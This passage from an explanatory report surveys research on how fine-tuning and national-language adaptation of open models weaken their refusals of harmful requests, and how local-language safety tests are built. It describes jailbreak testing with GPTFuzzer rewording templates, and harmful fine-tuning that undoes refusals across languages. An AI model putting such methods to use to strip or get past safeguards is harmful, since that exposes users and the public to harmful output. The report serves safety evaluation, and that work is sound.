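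The protection did help when the training data contained only a few harmful examples, as a dataset collected from the web might by accident. When 5 percent of the training examples were harmful, the locked Llama-3.1-8B model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful test requests. At 15 percent, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Knowing where refusals arise therefore does not guarantee that a team can protect them there.

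### Benign training in nine languages

Most of the experiments above used English. Hawkins and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in other languages. They used Google's Gemini to write 1,000 harmless English requests with answers, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The English originals and the translations made nine datasets with nearly the same content.

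The researchers trained six chat models on each dataset: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each combination with three random seeds and two training lengths, which produced 324 models. Another 27 models trained with different settings and the six original chat models bring the total to 357.

The team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method with which the Jupiter-N team added Welsh. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices, A and B:

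W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r sets the size of A and B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Training so few numbers makes LoRA cheap enough for small teams. The factor α/r scales the addition to W. Although the original weights stay in the file unchanged, the model computes its answers with W′, so LoRA can weaken refusals too.

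Hawkins and colleagues mostly used a strong setting, α/r = 8, to ensure that 1,000 examples would have an effect. They repeated part of the work with a gentler setting of 2. They tested the models on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests in English and in the training language. Native speakers checked the translations and rewrote them where necessary. The table gives compliance rates for the smaller model of each family after one epoch. "Local" means the training language.

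| Model | Training language | English: parent | English: gentle | English: strong | Local: parent | Local: gentle | Local: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
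| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

The damage is clearest in Gemma-3-1B. When the model was trained on Portuguese, the gentle training setting weakened refusals in English less than the strong one did, but it still more than doubled compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese. The choice of setting therefore can't explain the whole effect.

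After strong training on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rose from 34.5 to 50.5 percent in English but fell from 23.0 to 13.7 percent in Hindi. A team that tested only in Hindi would conclude that the model had become safer. But under the gentle setting, compliance in Hindi rose slightly, by about ten requests, which is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Unusable answers also lower the compliance rate, so strong training may have damaged the model's Hindi answers without adding any refusals. The published rates aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

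Qwen3-0.6B complied less often after every run in the table, perhaps because of the general loss of quality mentioned earlier. Fine-tuning also had few refusals to remove, since the model already complied with 83.2 percent of the English requests.

The larger model of each family changed less, but its changes were harder to predict. Training Gemma-3-4B on English barely changed its compliance in English. Training it on other languages generally lowered its English compliance while raising compliance in the language of training, sometimes sharply. After training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original model, an increase that testing in English would not have revealed.

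Ordinary quality scores also gave little indication of increased compliance with harmful requests. Hawkins and colleagues ran a short version of MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, on all the models. Scores and compliance rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Gemma-3-1B answered harmless requests about as willingly as before, while its compliance with harmful ones more than doubled. In both 1-billion-parameter models, compliance in the local language rose more for languages with a larger presence online. Perhaps these small models could write a usable harmful answer only in languages they handled fairly well. The correlation is based on nine languages, and in the larger models it was weaker and not statistically significant.

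Poor translation makes the results for some languages hard to interpret. Native speakers found 17 percent of sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in any other language. The team also translated the models' answers into English for the judge. In samples, 74 percent of these translations were accurate for Irish and Tagalog, compared with at least 91 percent for the other languages.

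### Measuring the drift

Hawkins and colleagues also examined whether training had moved the models' internal representation of harm. They used 44 harmful requests, one per SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones, all in English. At each layer they recorded the activation for the last token of every request and computed a safety direction in the same way as the refusal direction:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

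The drift is the difference between this vector after and before training:

Δv = v(adapted) − v(parent)

In a two-dimensional example, if the harmful requests average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 1), then v is (4, 1). If training moves the harmful average to (4, 4) and leaves the harmless average unchanged, v becomes (3, 3). The drift is then (−1, 2), with a length of √5, or about 2.2. For the real models, the team took the drift at a layer 80 percent of the way through each one. Real activations have too many dimensions to plot, so the team reduced the drift to the two dimensions in which the models differed most, then measured each model's distance from its parent.

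Fine-tuned models that drifted further from their parent did not consistently refuse less. In both Llama models, compliance rose most in the fine-tuned versions that had drifted least. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, small drifts went with more refusals, and larger ones with a return to the parent's compliance rate. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern. Training on English produced the largest drift in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance the least.

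These results don't refute the idea that training shifts the part of the model that refusal depends on, but they do show that the length of this shift is a poor predictor of behavior. Its direction should matter as well, because a long movement that leaves harmful requests above the threshold does no damage. The measure also misses one kind of shift completely. If training moves the activations for harmful and harmless requests by the same amount s, then

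(mean(harmful) + s) − (mean(harmless) + s) = v

and the drift is zero. In the simplified example above, just such a shift stopped most refusals. Lee and colleagues' classifier lost its accuracy when scores moved past a fixed cutoff, which suggests that shifts of this kind deserve attention, though they measured them after harmful training.

### Whether the damage crosses languages

The evidence suggests that a model's refusals are largely shared across languages, so training in Thai could weaken refusals in other languages too. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples in a single language. They then tested the models in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Tagalog, and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge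 models agreed. Training in English or Hindi, for example, increased harmful answers in the other languages too, and the models could still answer ordinary questions in those languages.

To find out why, the researchers estimated which weight changes had weakened refusals in each language. Changing 20 percent of the weights was enough to undo refusals in all the languages tested, and the sets of weights for different languages overlapped. The same changes also weakened refusals in models adapted to new languages. Adaptation apparently leaves much of the parent model's refusal mechanism in the same weights, so a later mistake by the local team can still disable it.

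Fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusals in other languages less reliably than fine-tuning on harmful data. Training on Portuguese weakened Gemma-3-1B's refusals in English, but it made Gemma-3-4B more compliant in Portuguese and not in English. One explanation consistent with both studies is that harmful examples directly counteract the shared mechanism, whereas benign examples disturb it by accident and in different ways. The type of data may not be the only cause, because the studies also used models of different sizes. Poppi and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while most of the models that Hawkins and colleagues trained had 4 billion or fewer.

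### From light fine-tuning to continued pretraining

Many national projects train their models much more heavily than Hawkins and colleagues did. The team used LoRA on a thousand short examples, which is a light adjustment, and did no continued pretraining on billions of words. Its only check on larger models covered three with 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained at the gentle setting on English and Hindi. Afterward, the Llama model complied more often in English, and the two Qwen models complied less often.

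Continued pretraining could be worse for refusals because it updates the weights over many more steps. But it might be milder in one respect, since plain text doesn't teach the model that every request gets an answer. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues measured how continued pretraining affects other skills learned in post-training. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of OLMo 2 on 200 million tokens of plain text in each of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo.

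When training updated all the weights, the models lost about a third of their scores on English tests of chat, instruction following and mathematics. A variant of LoRA reduced the loss to 9.0 percent for the smaller model and 6.1 percent for the larger. The researchers cite the data's format as one cause. Chat models are trained on text with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and plain text has none. Training on plain text could plausibly weaken refusals for the same reason, but these scores, like the IFEval drop in SEA-LION, are only indirect evidence.

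In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then used a classifier to measure toxicity, the tendency to produce hateful text about groups of people, and recorded how often each model answered ordinary Chinese prompts in Chinese.

| Model | Toxicity score, Chinese prompts | Answers in Chinese |
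|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b (pretrained) | 24.80 | 79.45% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (parent) | 0.22 | 0.95% |
| After full continued pretraining | 5.74 | 83.50% |
| After LoRA, lower learning rate | 0.79 | 28.85% |
| After LoRA, higher learning rate | 7.97 | 90.85% |

Toxicity rose from 0.22 to 5.74 in Chinese but only from 0.03 to 0.05 in English. At the lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, LoRA appears to protect the model, but this may be because the model changed so little. It still answered most Chinese prompts in another language, so it had also learned less of what the team wanted. At the higher rate, the LoRA model wrote Chinese more often than the model produced by full training, and it was also more toxic.

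The parent almost never answered in Chinese, so its low toxicity score is weak evidence of how safely it would have written the language. Some of the later toxicity may have come from new fluency rather than a loss of trained behavior, which would fit the nearly unchanged English score. The adapted model also remained much less toxic than the pretrained one, so some of Meta's safety training seems to have carried over into Chinese. However, low toxicity doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests, since it can explain how to commit fraud in polite language.

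Both experiments are small compared with national projects. AI Singapore adapted Gemma-2-9B using 200 billion tokens, 200 times as many as Li and Lee used and 1,000 times as many as Yamaguchi and colleagues used for each language. Tests of finished national models cover training on that scale, but those models have usually also gone through instruction tuning, preference training or merging, any of which can remove or restore refusals.

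## National models tested against the models they were built on

Since 2025, four research teams have tested national models alongside the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that many of them come from. Their results support the claim that adaptation made a model less safe only if five things are true:

1. The parent refused the harmful requests.
2. The developers started from the same checkpoint that the researchers tested as the parent.
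3. The researchers gave both models the same requests in the same language, and judged the answers in the same way.
4. The adapted model complied with more of the requests.
5. Nothing other than the adaptation explains the difference.

Researchers can easily overlook that they are comparing a national model with the wrong checkpoint. If a project starts from a company's pretrained checkpoint and researchers compare the result with the company's chat model, neither model was built from the other. A lower refusal rate in the project's model may only mean that the company did more safety training.

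Ruling out other explanations is even harder, because a test of a finished model measures the combined effect of every training stage and any merging. Results also vary by chance between training runs, as Fraser and colleagues showed by repeating them, and researchers who test a released model see only one run.

### Typhoon and the Nordic model against Llama 3

The largest reported difference comes from Chae and colleagues, who compared Llama 3 with the Thai model Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model, all instruction-tuned. They chose ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 templates from GPTFuzzer, a tool that rewords requests to get past refusals, and collected 750 outputs per model.

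| Model | Developer | Harmful outputs, original requests | Harmful outputs, reworded requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 of 10 | 117 of 750 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 of 10 | 255 of 750 | 34.0% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 of 10 | 531 of 750 | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 242 of 750 | 32.3% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 of 10 | 274 of 750 | 36.5% |
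| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 552 of 750 | 73.6% |
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 1 of 10 | 109 of 750 | 14.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 426 of 750 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 461 of 750 | 61.5% |

Typhoon's attack success rate was 2.2 times that of Llama3-8B, and the Nordic model's was 4.5 times. Chae and colleagues describe the increase as roughly two to three times, which understates the Nordic result. They also contrast Llama with a group of models from mainly domestic companies. Attack success rates in that group range from about 32 to 74 percent, but only Typhoon and the Nordic model derive from Llama 3. Ministral, Mistral's own model, has the highest rate, so a high rate alone does not show that a model lost safety behavior from the model it was built on.

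On the original requests, Llama and Typhoon differ by only one answer, which means little. The difference between Llama and the Nordic model is harder to dismiss. They disagreed on five requests, and each time the Nordic model complied and Llama refused. If the two models were equally prone to comply, the chance of all five disagreements going this way would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

The 750 reworded requests are also weaker evidence than 750 independent requests would be, because they come from only ten originals. Typhoon gave 138 more harmful outputs than Llama. Each original accounts for 75 outputs, so a change in how Typhoon handles two originals could produce the whole difference. Two of the ten ask for a historical argument in defense of colonialism or slavery, which some developers would let a model write as a debating exercise. The Nordic model gave 414 more harmful outputs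 than Llama, a difference that would require a change on at least six originals.

The team lists its requests in English, so the results apply to English rather than Thai or Swedish. One advantage of using English is that new fluency can't explain the higher rates, because neither adapted model had improved in that language. Native speakers rated the fluency of English answers at 4.2 out of 5 for both Llama and Typhoon, and 3.3 for the Nordic model.

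Chae and colleagues used only one attack method, and they acknowledge that others, such as attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, might change the ranking. They also note that their six languages underrepresent the Global South, and that most developers of sovereign models don't disclose their training data.

### Which version of Llama 3 the two projects started from

On the card for its base model, AI Sweden says it continued the pretraining of Meta-Llama-3-8B on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. Meta-Llama-3-8B is Meta's pretrained checkpoint, without the "Instruct" label, and is not the Llama 3 model that Chae and colleagues tested. The model tree for AI Sweden's *Llama-3-8B-instruct-q8-gguf*, a compressed version of its chat model, also shows that the chat model was built from the base model, and the base model from Meta's pretrained checkpoint.

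The Nordic chat model therefore never had Meta's refusal training. It learned to follow instructions from a dataset by 42labs, members of AI Sweden's community, so any trained refusals would have had to come from that dataset. AI Sweden says the training run took 12 hours on eight nodes and went through the data one and a half times.

The difference of 55.2 points between the Nordic model and Llama's chat version combines two effects:

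55.2 = (effect of the Nordic pretraining) + (effect of having AI Sweden's instruction training instead of Meta's post-training)

To isolate the effect of the Nordic pretraining, someone would have to train Meta's pretrained checkpoint on the 42labs dataset without the Nordic text and run the same test on the resulting model. If it also gave harmful outputs about 70 percent of the time, the Nordic pretraining would have contributed almost nothing. Chae and colleagues say their result confirms the finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning makes models less safe, but Qi and colleagues tested the same chat models before and after training.

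Typhoon probably has the same history, though its documentation is less explicit. The developers label typhoon-ai's *llama-3-typhoon-v1.5-8b* as "pretrained only" and state that it has no moderation mechanisms, a description they would be unlikely to use if they had started from Meta's chat model. On the card for the chat version, SCB 10X's *Llama-3-Typhoon-v1.5-8B*, they mention "some level of guardrails". A little safety training of its own would be consistent with Typhoon's result, which falls between Llama's and the Nordic model's.

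Typhoon 1.5X, a later release, merges the weights of Typhoon 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, according to the hosting company Featherless' page *llama-3-typhoon-v1.5x-8b-instruct* (2024). The name Typhoon-Llama3-8B could refer to either release. Chae and colleagues may therefore have tested a model that received part of Meta's refusal training, though the merge may have weakened it.

In English, the two national models were easier to misuse than Meta's chat model. The reason hardly matters to a ministry choosing between Meta's model and one of these two, but it matters to a developer who wants to fix the Nordic model, because the developer has to add refusals rather than restore Meta's.

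### Ten models in Indonesian and its regional languages

In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested models in the languages their users speak. They wrote and adapted 2,514 requests in formal Indonesian and prepared 500 of them in four other varieties: colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers corrected the translations and replaced foreign details with local ones, for example changing a US social security number to an Indonesian identity number. About 41 percent of the requests concern Indonesian matters, including ethnic stereotypes, separatism and religious insults.

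GPT-4o judged each answer using a list of yes-or-no questions, and a single "yes" marked the answer as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. The first column covers the 2,014 formal requests outside the set of 500, and the models are sorted by that column.

| Model | Formal (2,014) | Formal (500) | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
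| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| SahabatAI 9B | 19.3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |

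Gemma 2, SEA-LION and the Indonesian model SahabatAI look like a clear case of safety declining in stages. One version of SEA-LION v3 builds on Gemma 2, and SahabatAI builds on SEA-LION. In formal Indonesian, the share of unsafe answers rises from 5.2 percent for Gemma 2 to 13.3 percent for SEA-LION and 19.3 percent for SahabatAI. Gemma 2's low rate shows that it had safe behavior to lose.

Azmi and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the SEA-LION model they tested. Their results table lists it as a 9-billion-parameter model, which points to the Gemma version, but a footnote names the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1. The conclusion reverses depending on which version they used, because SEA-LION's rate of 13.3 percent is more than twice Gemma's but only a little over half of Llama's 24.4 percent.

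The two versions also started from different checkpoints, a pretrained one for Gemma and an instruction-tuned one for Llama. A higher rate than Gemma's could therefore mean that the project had acquired only part of Google's safety training, through merging. If the test used the Llama version, it is a rare comparison in which both checkpoints match, and the adapted model was the safer one.

SahabatAI's name refers to Gemma 2 and to continued pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the project started from a SEA-LION checkpoint with or without instruction training. Its unsafe rate is 14 points higher than that of Google's Gemma 2 chat model in formal Indonesian and 15 points higher in colloquial Indonesian. The developers may have removed safety training, or they may have started from a model that lacked most of it.

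The team tested each model only in languages it officially supported, so these models can't be compared with Gemma or Llama in Javanese or Sundanese. SEA-LION and SahabatAI can be compared with each other, and their rates of unsafe answers in Javanese are almost equal. In Sundanese, SahabatAI gave 174 unsafe answers out of 500 and SEA-LION gave 129, a difference of about three standard errors. SahabatAI's Sundanese rate is also far above its rate for the same 500 requests in formal Indonesian. Without a Gemma result in Sundanese, that gap could equally have existed in Gemma already.

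Even for individual requests, results in one variety don't reliably predict results in another. The team found that, of the requests that drew an unsafe answer from SahabatAI in at least one of two varieties, on average only about a third did so in both.

"Unsafe" also covers more here than compliance with harmful requests. It includes false statements about Indonesian public figures, one-sided answers about disputed history and claims that supernatural events are scientifically proven. A model that knows little about Indonesia could score badly even if it still refuses every request its base model refused. The difference between Gemma and SahabatAI may therefore include factual errors, although a model adapted to Indonesian should make fewer of them.

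Results depend heavily on the individual project. Sailor2 and SeaLLMs v3 both come from continued pretraining, yet Sailor2 had the highest rate in every variety where both were tested and SeaLLMs the lowest of the regional models. Azmi and colleagues left out two other Indonesian models, Cendol and Komodo, because the models' answers were too poor to evaluate. They used only direct requests and a single judge model, which they warn may misread cultural nuance.

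### Twelve models in Kazakh and Russian

People in Kazakhstan use both Kazakh and Russian, often in the same sentence. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models with 3,786 prompts in Kazakh and 4,383 in Russian. Native speakers translated and localized most of the prompts from a Chinese safety test, and wrote others about Kazakh and Russian politics, history and society. A third of the prompts are direct harmful requests, a third hide the harmful purpose, and a third sound alarming but are harmless.

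GPT-4o again judged the answers. On 1,000 answers in each language, it agreed with human raters about 90 percent of the time on whether an answer was safe. Some of that agreement would occur by chance because most answers are safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.595 for Kazakh and 0.522 for Russian.

Claude gave the highest share of safe answers in Kazakh (96.5 percent), and YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, gave the highest share in Russian (93.6 percent). Aya101, a multilingual model not built specifically for Kazakhstan, had the lowest share in Kazakh (72.4 percent). KazLLM-1.0-8B, one of the three Kazakh-centered models, had the lowest share in Russian (78.0 percent).

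KazLLM comes in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, both of which Llama 3.1 also comes in. Sherkala-Chat, the third Kazakh-centered model, has 8 billion. Llama 3.1 is therefore a plausible base model for all three, but the matching sizes don't prove it or show which checkpoint the developers started from.

If the smaller KazLLM was built on Llama 3.1, it seems to be less safe than its base model. In Kazakh, 25.2 percent of its answers are unsafe, compared with 14.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a difference of about 420 answers. In English, the unsafe share rises from 1.7 to 5.5 percent, which is stronger evidence of a decline because Llama was already fluent in English and had plenty of refusal training in it.

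The larger KazLLM shows no such decline. It is as safe as Llama 3.1 70B in Kazakh and slightly safer in Russian and English. Sherkala-Chat is slightly safer than Llama 3.1 8B in Kazakh, about equal in Russian and less safe in English. The judge disagreed with human raters on nearly one answer in ten, so differences of a point or two mean little. But only one of the three models got clearly worse in Kazakh and Russian, so it is hard to argue that Kazakh adaptation in itself damages safety.

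The Kazakh scores also leave some doubt about whether the supposed parent model refused in the first place. Goloburda and colleagues count an answer as safe if it offers general, harmless information, and this was the most common kind of safe answer in both Kazakh and Russian. Refusals were much rarer in Kazakh. The researchers suspect that models often failed to understand Kazakh prompts, which is also why an untuned model got a perfect score in the Hausa test by Lemofouet and colleagues. Several open models also answered Kazakh questions in Russian or English despite instructions to use Kazakh.

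Llama 3.1 8B was already less safe on local topics before adaptation. It gave unsafe answers to 33 percent of the Kazakh prompts about topics sensitive in Kazakhstan (353 of 1,062), compared with 7 percent of the other Kazakh prompts (182 of 2,724). An adapted model that fails on the same topics has inherited this weakness from its base model.

Goloburda and colleagues also tested 500 prompts that mix Kazakh and Russian, as many people in Kazakhstan do when they speak. Llama 3.1 70B gave 86 unsafe answers to these, compared with 50 to the Kazakh versions and 34 to the Russian ones. None of the four models in this test was Kazakh-centered, so even the best available comparison for Kazakhstan doesn't cover how its national models handle mixed Kazakh and Russian.

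### Twenty-four models in Thai

The study with the most pairs, *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026), found no general pattern. It sent 1,954 harmful Thai requests to 24 models. Just under half of the requests were translated from an English test and revised by native speakers, and the rest are specific to Thai culture. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether every answer was harmful, and the researchers averaged the two results. Gemini was more lenient, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.974).

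Many of the 24 models belong to the same families. The team tested four Typhoon 2 models named after Llama 3.1 or 3.2, two Typhoon 2.1 models named after Gemma 3, and two SEA-LION v3 models named after Llama. It also tested two OpenThaiGPT models, which come from the Qwen2.5 family according to *OpenThaiGPT 1.5* (2024). The list also includes Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of matching sizes, so there are about nine pairs for comparison.

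Ukarapol and colleagues compared multilingual models with their Thai or Southeast Asian versions and found no consistent trend. They show the comparison as a chart and don't discuss individual pairs. They attribute the mixed results to the data, especially whether developers include safety examples and filter out harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying the data.

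The starting checkpoints of these models are uncertain, except for the 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION. The mixed trend could therefore combine models that lost refusals with models that started with few and gained some.

Typhoon 2 also had an advantage in this test because its developers had already used 19.2 percent of the requests for safety training before the researchers cleaned and reused them. A low rate on those requests would partly reflect training on the test itself. Several of the researchers worked for the corporate group behind Typhoon, and one is also a Typhoon developer.

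SeaLLMs v3 7B did about as well as the leading commercial models, which is consistent with its low rate of unsafe responses in Indonesian. This is the best evidence that a regional model can be comparatively safe in local languages. Neither study reports a comparison between SeaLLMs and its parent, so these results don't show that it is safer than the model it was built on. Ukarapol and colleagues also included no harmless requests, so the good score could partly reflect over-refusal.

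Larger models were safer than smaller ones from the same family, and harmful requests tied to Thai culture succeeded more often than general ones. Comparing a national model with a parent model of a different size, or comparing results from tests with different shares of local content, would therefore be misleading.

### The pairs side by side

The table below lists the pairs for which the studies give figures. For Typhoon and the Nordic model, the rate is the attack success rate on reworded requests. For the others, it is the percentage of unsafe answers, which for the Kazakh study is 100 minus the published percentage of safe answers. The rates are comparable within a row but not between studies. In every row, the researchers tested an instruction-tuned version of the parent, even if the project had started from a different checkpoint.

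At most one row compares an adapted model with the documented checkpoint it was built from. That row is SEA-LION v3, if Azmi and colleagues used the Llama version, and the adapted model was safer than its parent. The largest apparent safety losses come from pairs where the tested parent isn't, or may not be, the checkpoint the adapted model started from, so they don't show how often adaptation removes trained refusals.

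The evidence is also dated. *ThaiSafetyBench* appeared in March 2026, but the newest adapted model it covers is Typhoon 2.1, from May 2025. None of the four studies covers Fanar-27B, Karnak, or the 2026 releases of SEA-LION.

| Parent | Adapted model | Starting checkpoint | Test language | Parent's rate | Adapted model's rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Typhoon | Probably pretrained | English | 15.6% | 34.0% | Chae and colleagues |
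| Llama 3 8B | Nordic model | Pretrained | English | 15.6% | 70.8% | Chae and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3, if the Gemma version | Pretrained, chat model merged in later | Formal Indonesian | 5.2% | 13.3% | Azmi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEA-LION v3, if the Llama version | Instruction-tuned | Formal Indonesian | 24.4% | 13.3% | Azmi and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | SahabatAI | Unclear | Formal Indonesian | 5.2% | 19.3% | Azmi and colleagues |
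| Gemma 2 9B | SahabatAI | Unclear | Colloquial Indonesian | 4.8% | 19.8% | Azmi and colleagues |
| SEA-LION v3 | SahabatAI | Unclear | Javanese | 25.0% | 26.6% | Azmi and colleagues |
| SEA-LION v3 | SahabatAI | Unclear | Sundanese | 25.8% | 34.8% | Azmi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (presumed) | KazLLM 8B | Unclear | Kazakh | 14.1% | 25.2% | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (presumed) | KazLLM 8B | Unclear | Russian | 15.3% | 22.0% | Goloburda and colleagues |
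| Llama 3.1 8B (presumed) | KazLLM 8B | Unclear | English | 1.7% | 5.5% | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B (presumed) | KazLLM 70B | Unclear | Kazakh | 12.0% | 11.9% | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B (presumed) | KazLLM 70B | Unclear | Russian | 14.5% | 12.5% | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B (presumed) | KazLLM 70B | Unclear | English | 4.3% | 2.8% | Goloburda and colleagues |
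| Llama 3.1 8B (presumed) | Sherkala-Chat | Unclear | Kazakh | 14.1% | 12.9% | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (presumed) | Sherkala-Chat | Unclear | Russian | 15.3% | 15.0% | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (presumed) | Sherkala-Chat | Unclear | English | 1.7% | 4.0% | Goloburda and colleagues |

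## Safety testing in local languages

The Indonesian, Kazakh and Thai tests relied on native speakers to correct the requests and on commercial models to judge the answers. A team working in a smaller language may find few speakers to make corrections and no model that can reliably judge answers in that language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) rates 15 of 58 African languages as fully ready for safety benchmarks, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. The continent's remaining languages need more basic support first.

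### How a test is made

A team first decides which harms to cover. It then writes requests, translates them into the local language, collects the models' answers, uses a judge model to classify the answers, and asks people to check a sample. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AFRIGUARD* for ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu.

The team drew its list of harms from an English safety benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, African policy papers, and advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa. A list taken only from American sources can omit whole subjects. When Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked experts from nine countries which prejudices mattered most in their own countries, the Indian group named caste, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).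 The American bias test that IMDA used as a starting point has no category for caste.

Azime and colleagues then used xAI's model Grok 3 to write about 500 scenarios for each language, including one in which a fake charity collects money for refugees in Goma. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful requests in English. The researchers chose Grok because other models lacked information about recent events in these countries or declined to write about sensitive topics.

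Native speakers rated at least 98.8 percent of the scenarios plausible and culturally authentic in nine of the ten languages, but only about 85 percent in Wolof. Wolof has the least web text of the ten, with 5 megabytes in one large collection compared with 2,400 for Swahili. It is also the only language the team placed in a mainly French-speaking setting. Grok may have been trained on less text about life in Senegal.

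The team translated the requests with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected them. Machine translations can contain many errors. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 requests each in Bengali and Malay and found errors in 71 percent of a language model's plain translations into Bengali and 36 percent of those into Malay. They then had models check each translation for problems such as lost harmful intent and rewrite the poor ones, and people reviewed the results. The error rates fell to 12 percent in Bengali and 3 percent in Malay. The remaining Bengali errors matter because a mistranslation can make a harmful request harmless, and a model is then right to answer it.

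Three native speakers labeled every AfriGuard request as safe or unsafe and chose its harm category. On average, all three agreed on the safety label for 98.8 percent of requests (Cohen's kappa 0.985) and on the category for 97.0 percent (0.977). But before calculating these figures, the team told annotators where agreement was low and asked them to review their work, without saying which labels were in dispute. The figures therefore show that three people could reach the same view, but are weaker evidence of how clear the requests were on first reading. In Wolof, agreement was perfect on both tasks, although raters had doubted roughly one scenario in seven.

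Public contests can bring in more contributors, but mostly for the larger languages. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile operators' industry association GSMA, grew out of an open challenge. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo make up 78.4 percent of it.

### Translated, localized and native requests

A translated request changes only the language of the original. A localized request keeps the harmful aim but replaces the people, places and customs with local ones. A native request is first written in the local language.

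Chinese participants in Singapore's exercise gave a mild example of what translation misses. The phrase "hit the porcelain" originally described an elderly person who fakes an injury to collect compensation. Someone might ask a model for jokes about old neighbors who hit the porcelain. A translator working from an English list of prejudices about old age would be unlikely to write that request, and an English speaker reading a literal translation of it would not realize it refers to fraud.

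Native requests are closer to what people write, but they have no English version to compare with. Translated requests have one, so they are better for testing whether language alone changes a model's answer. Localized requests fall between the two, because a changed answer may come from the new language or the new setting.

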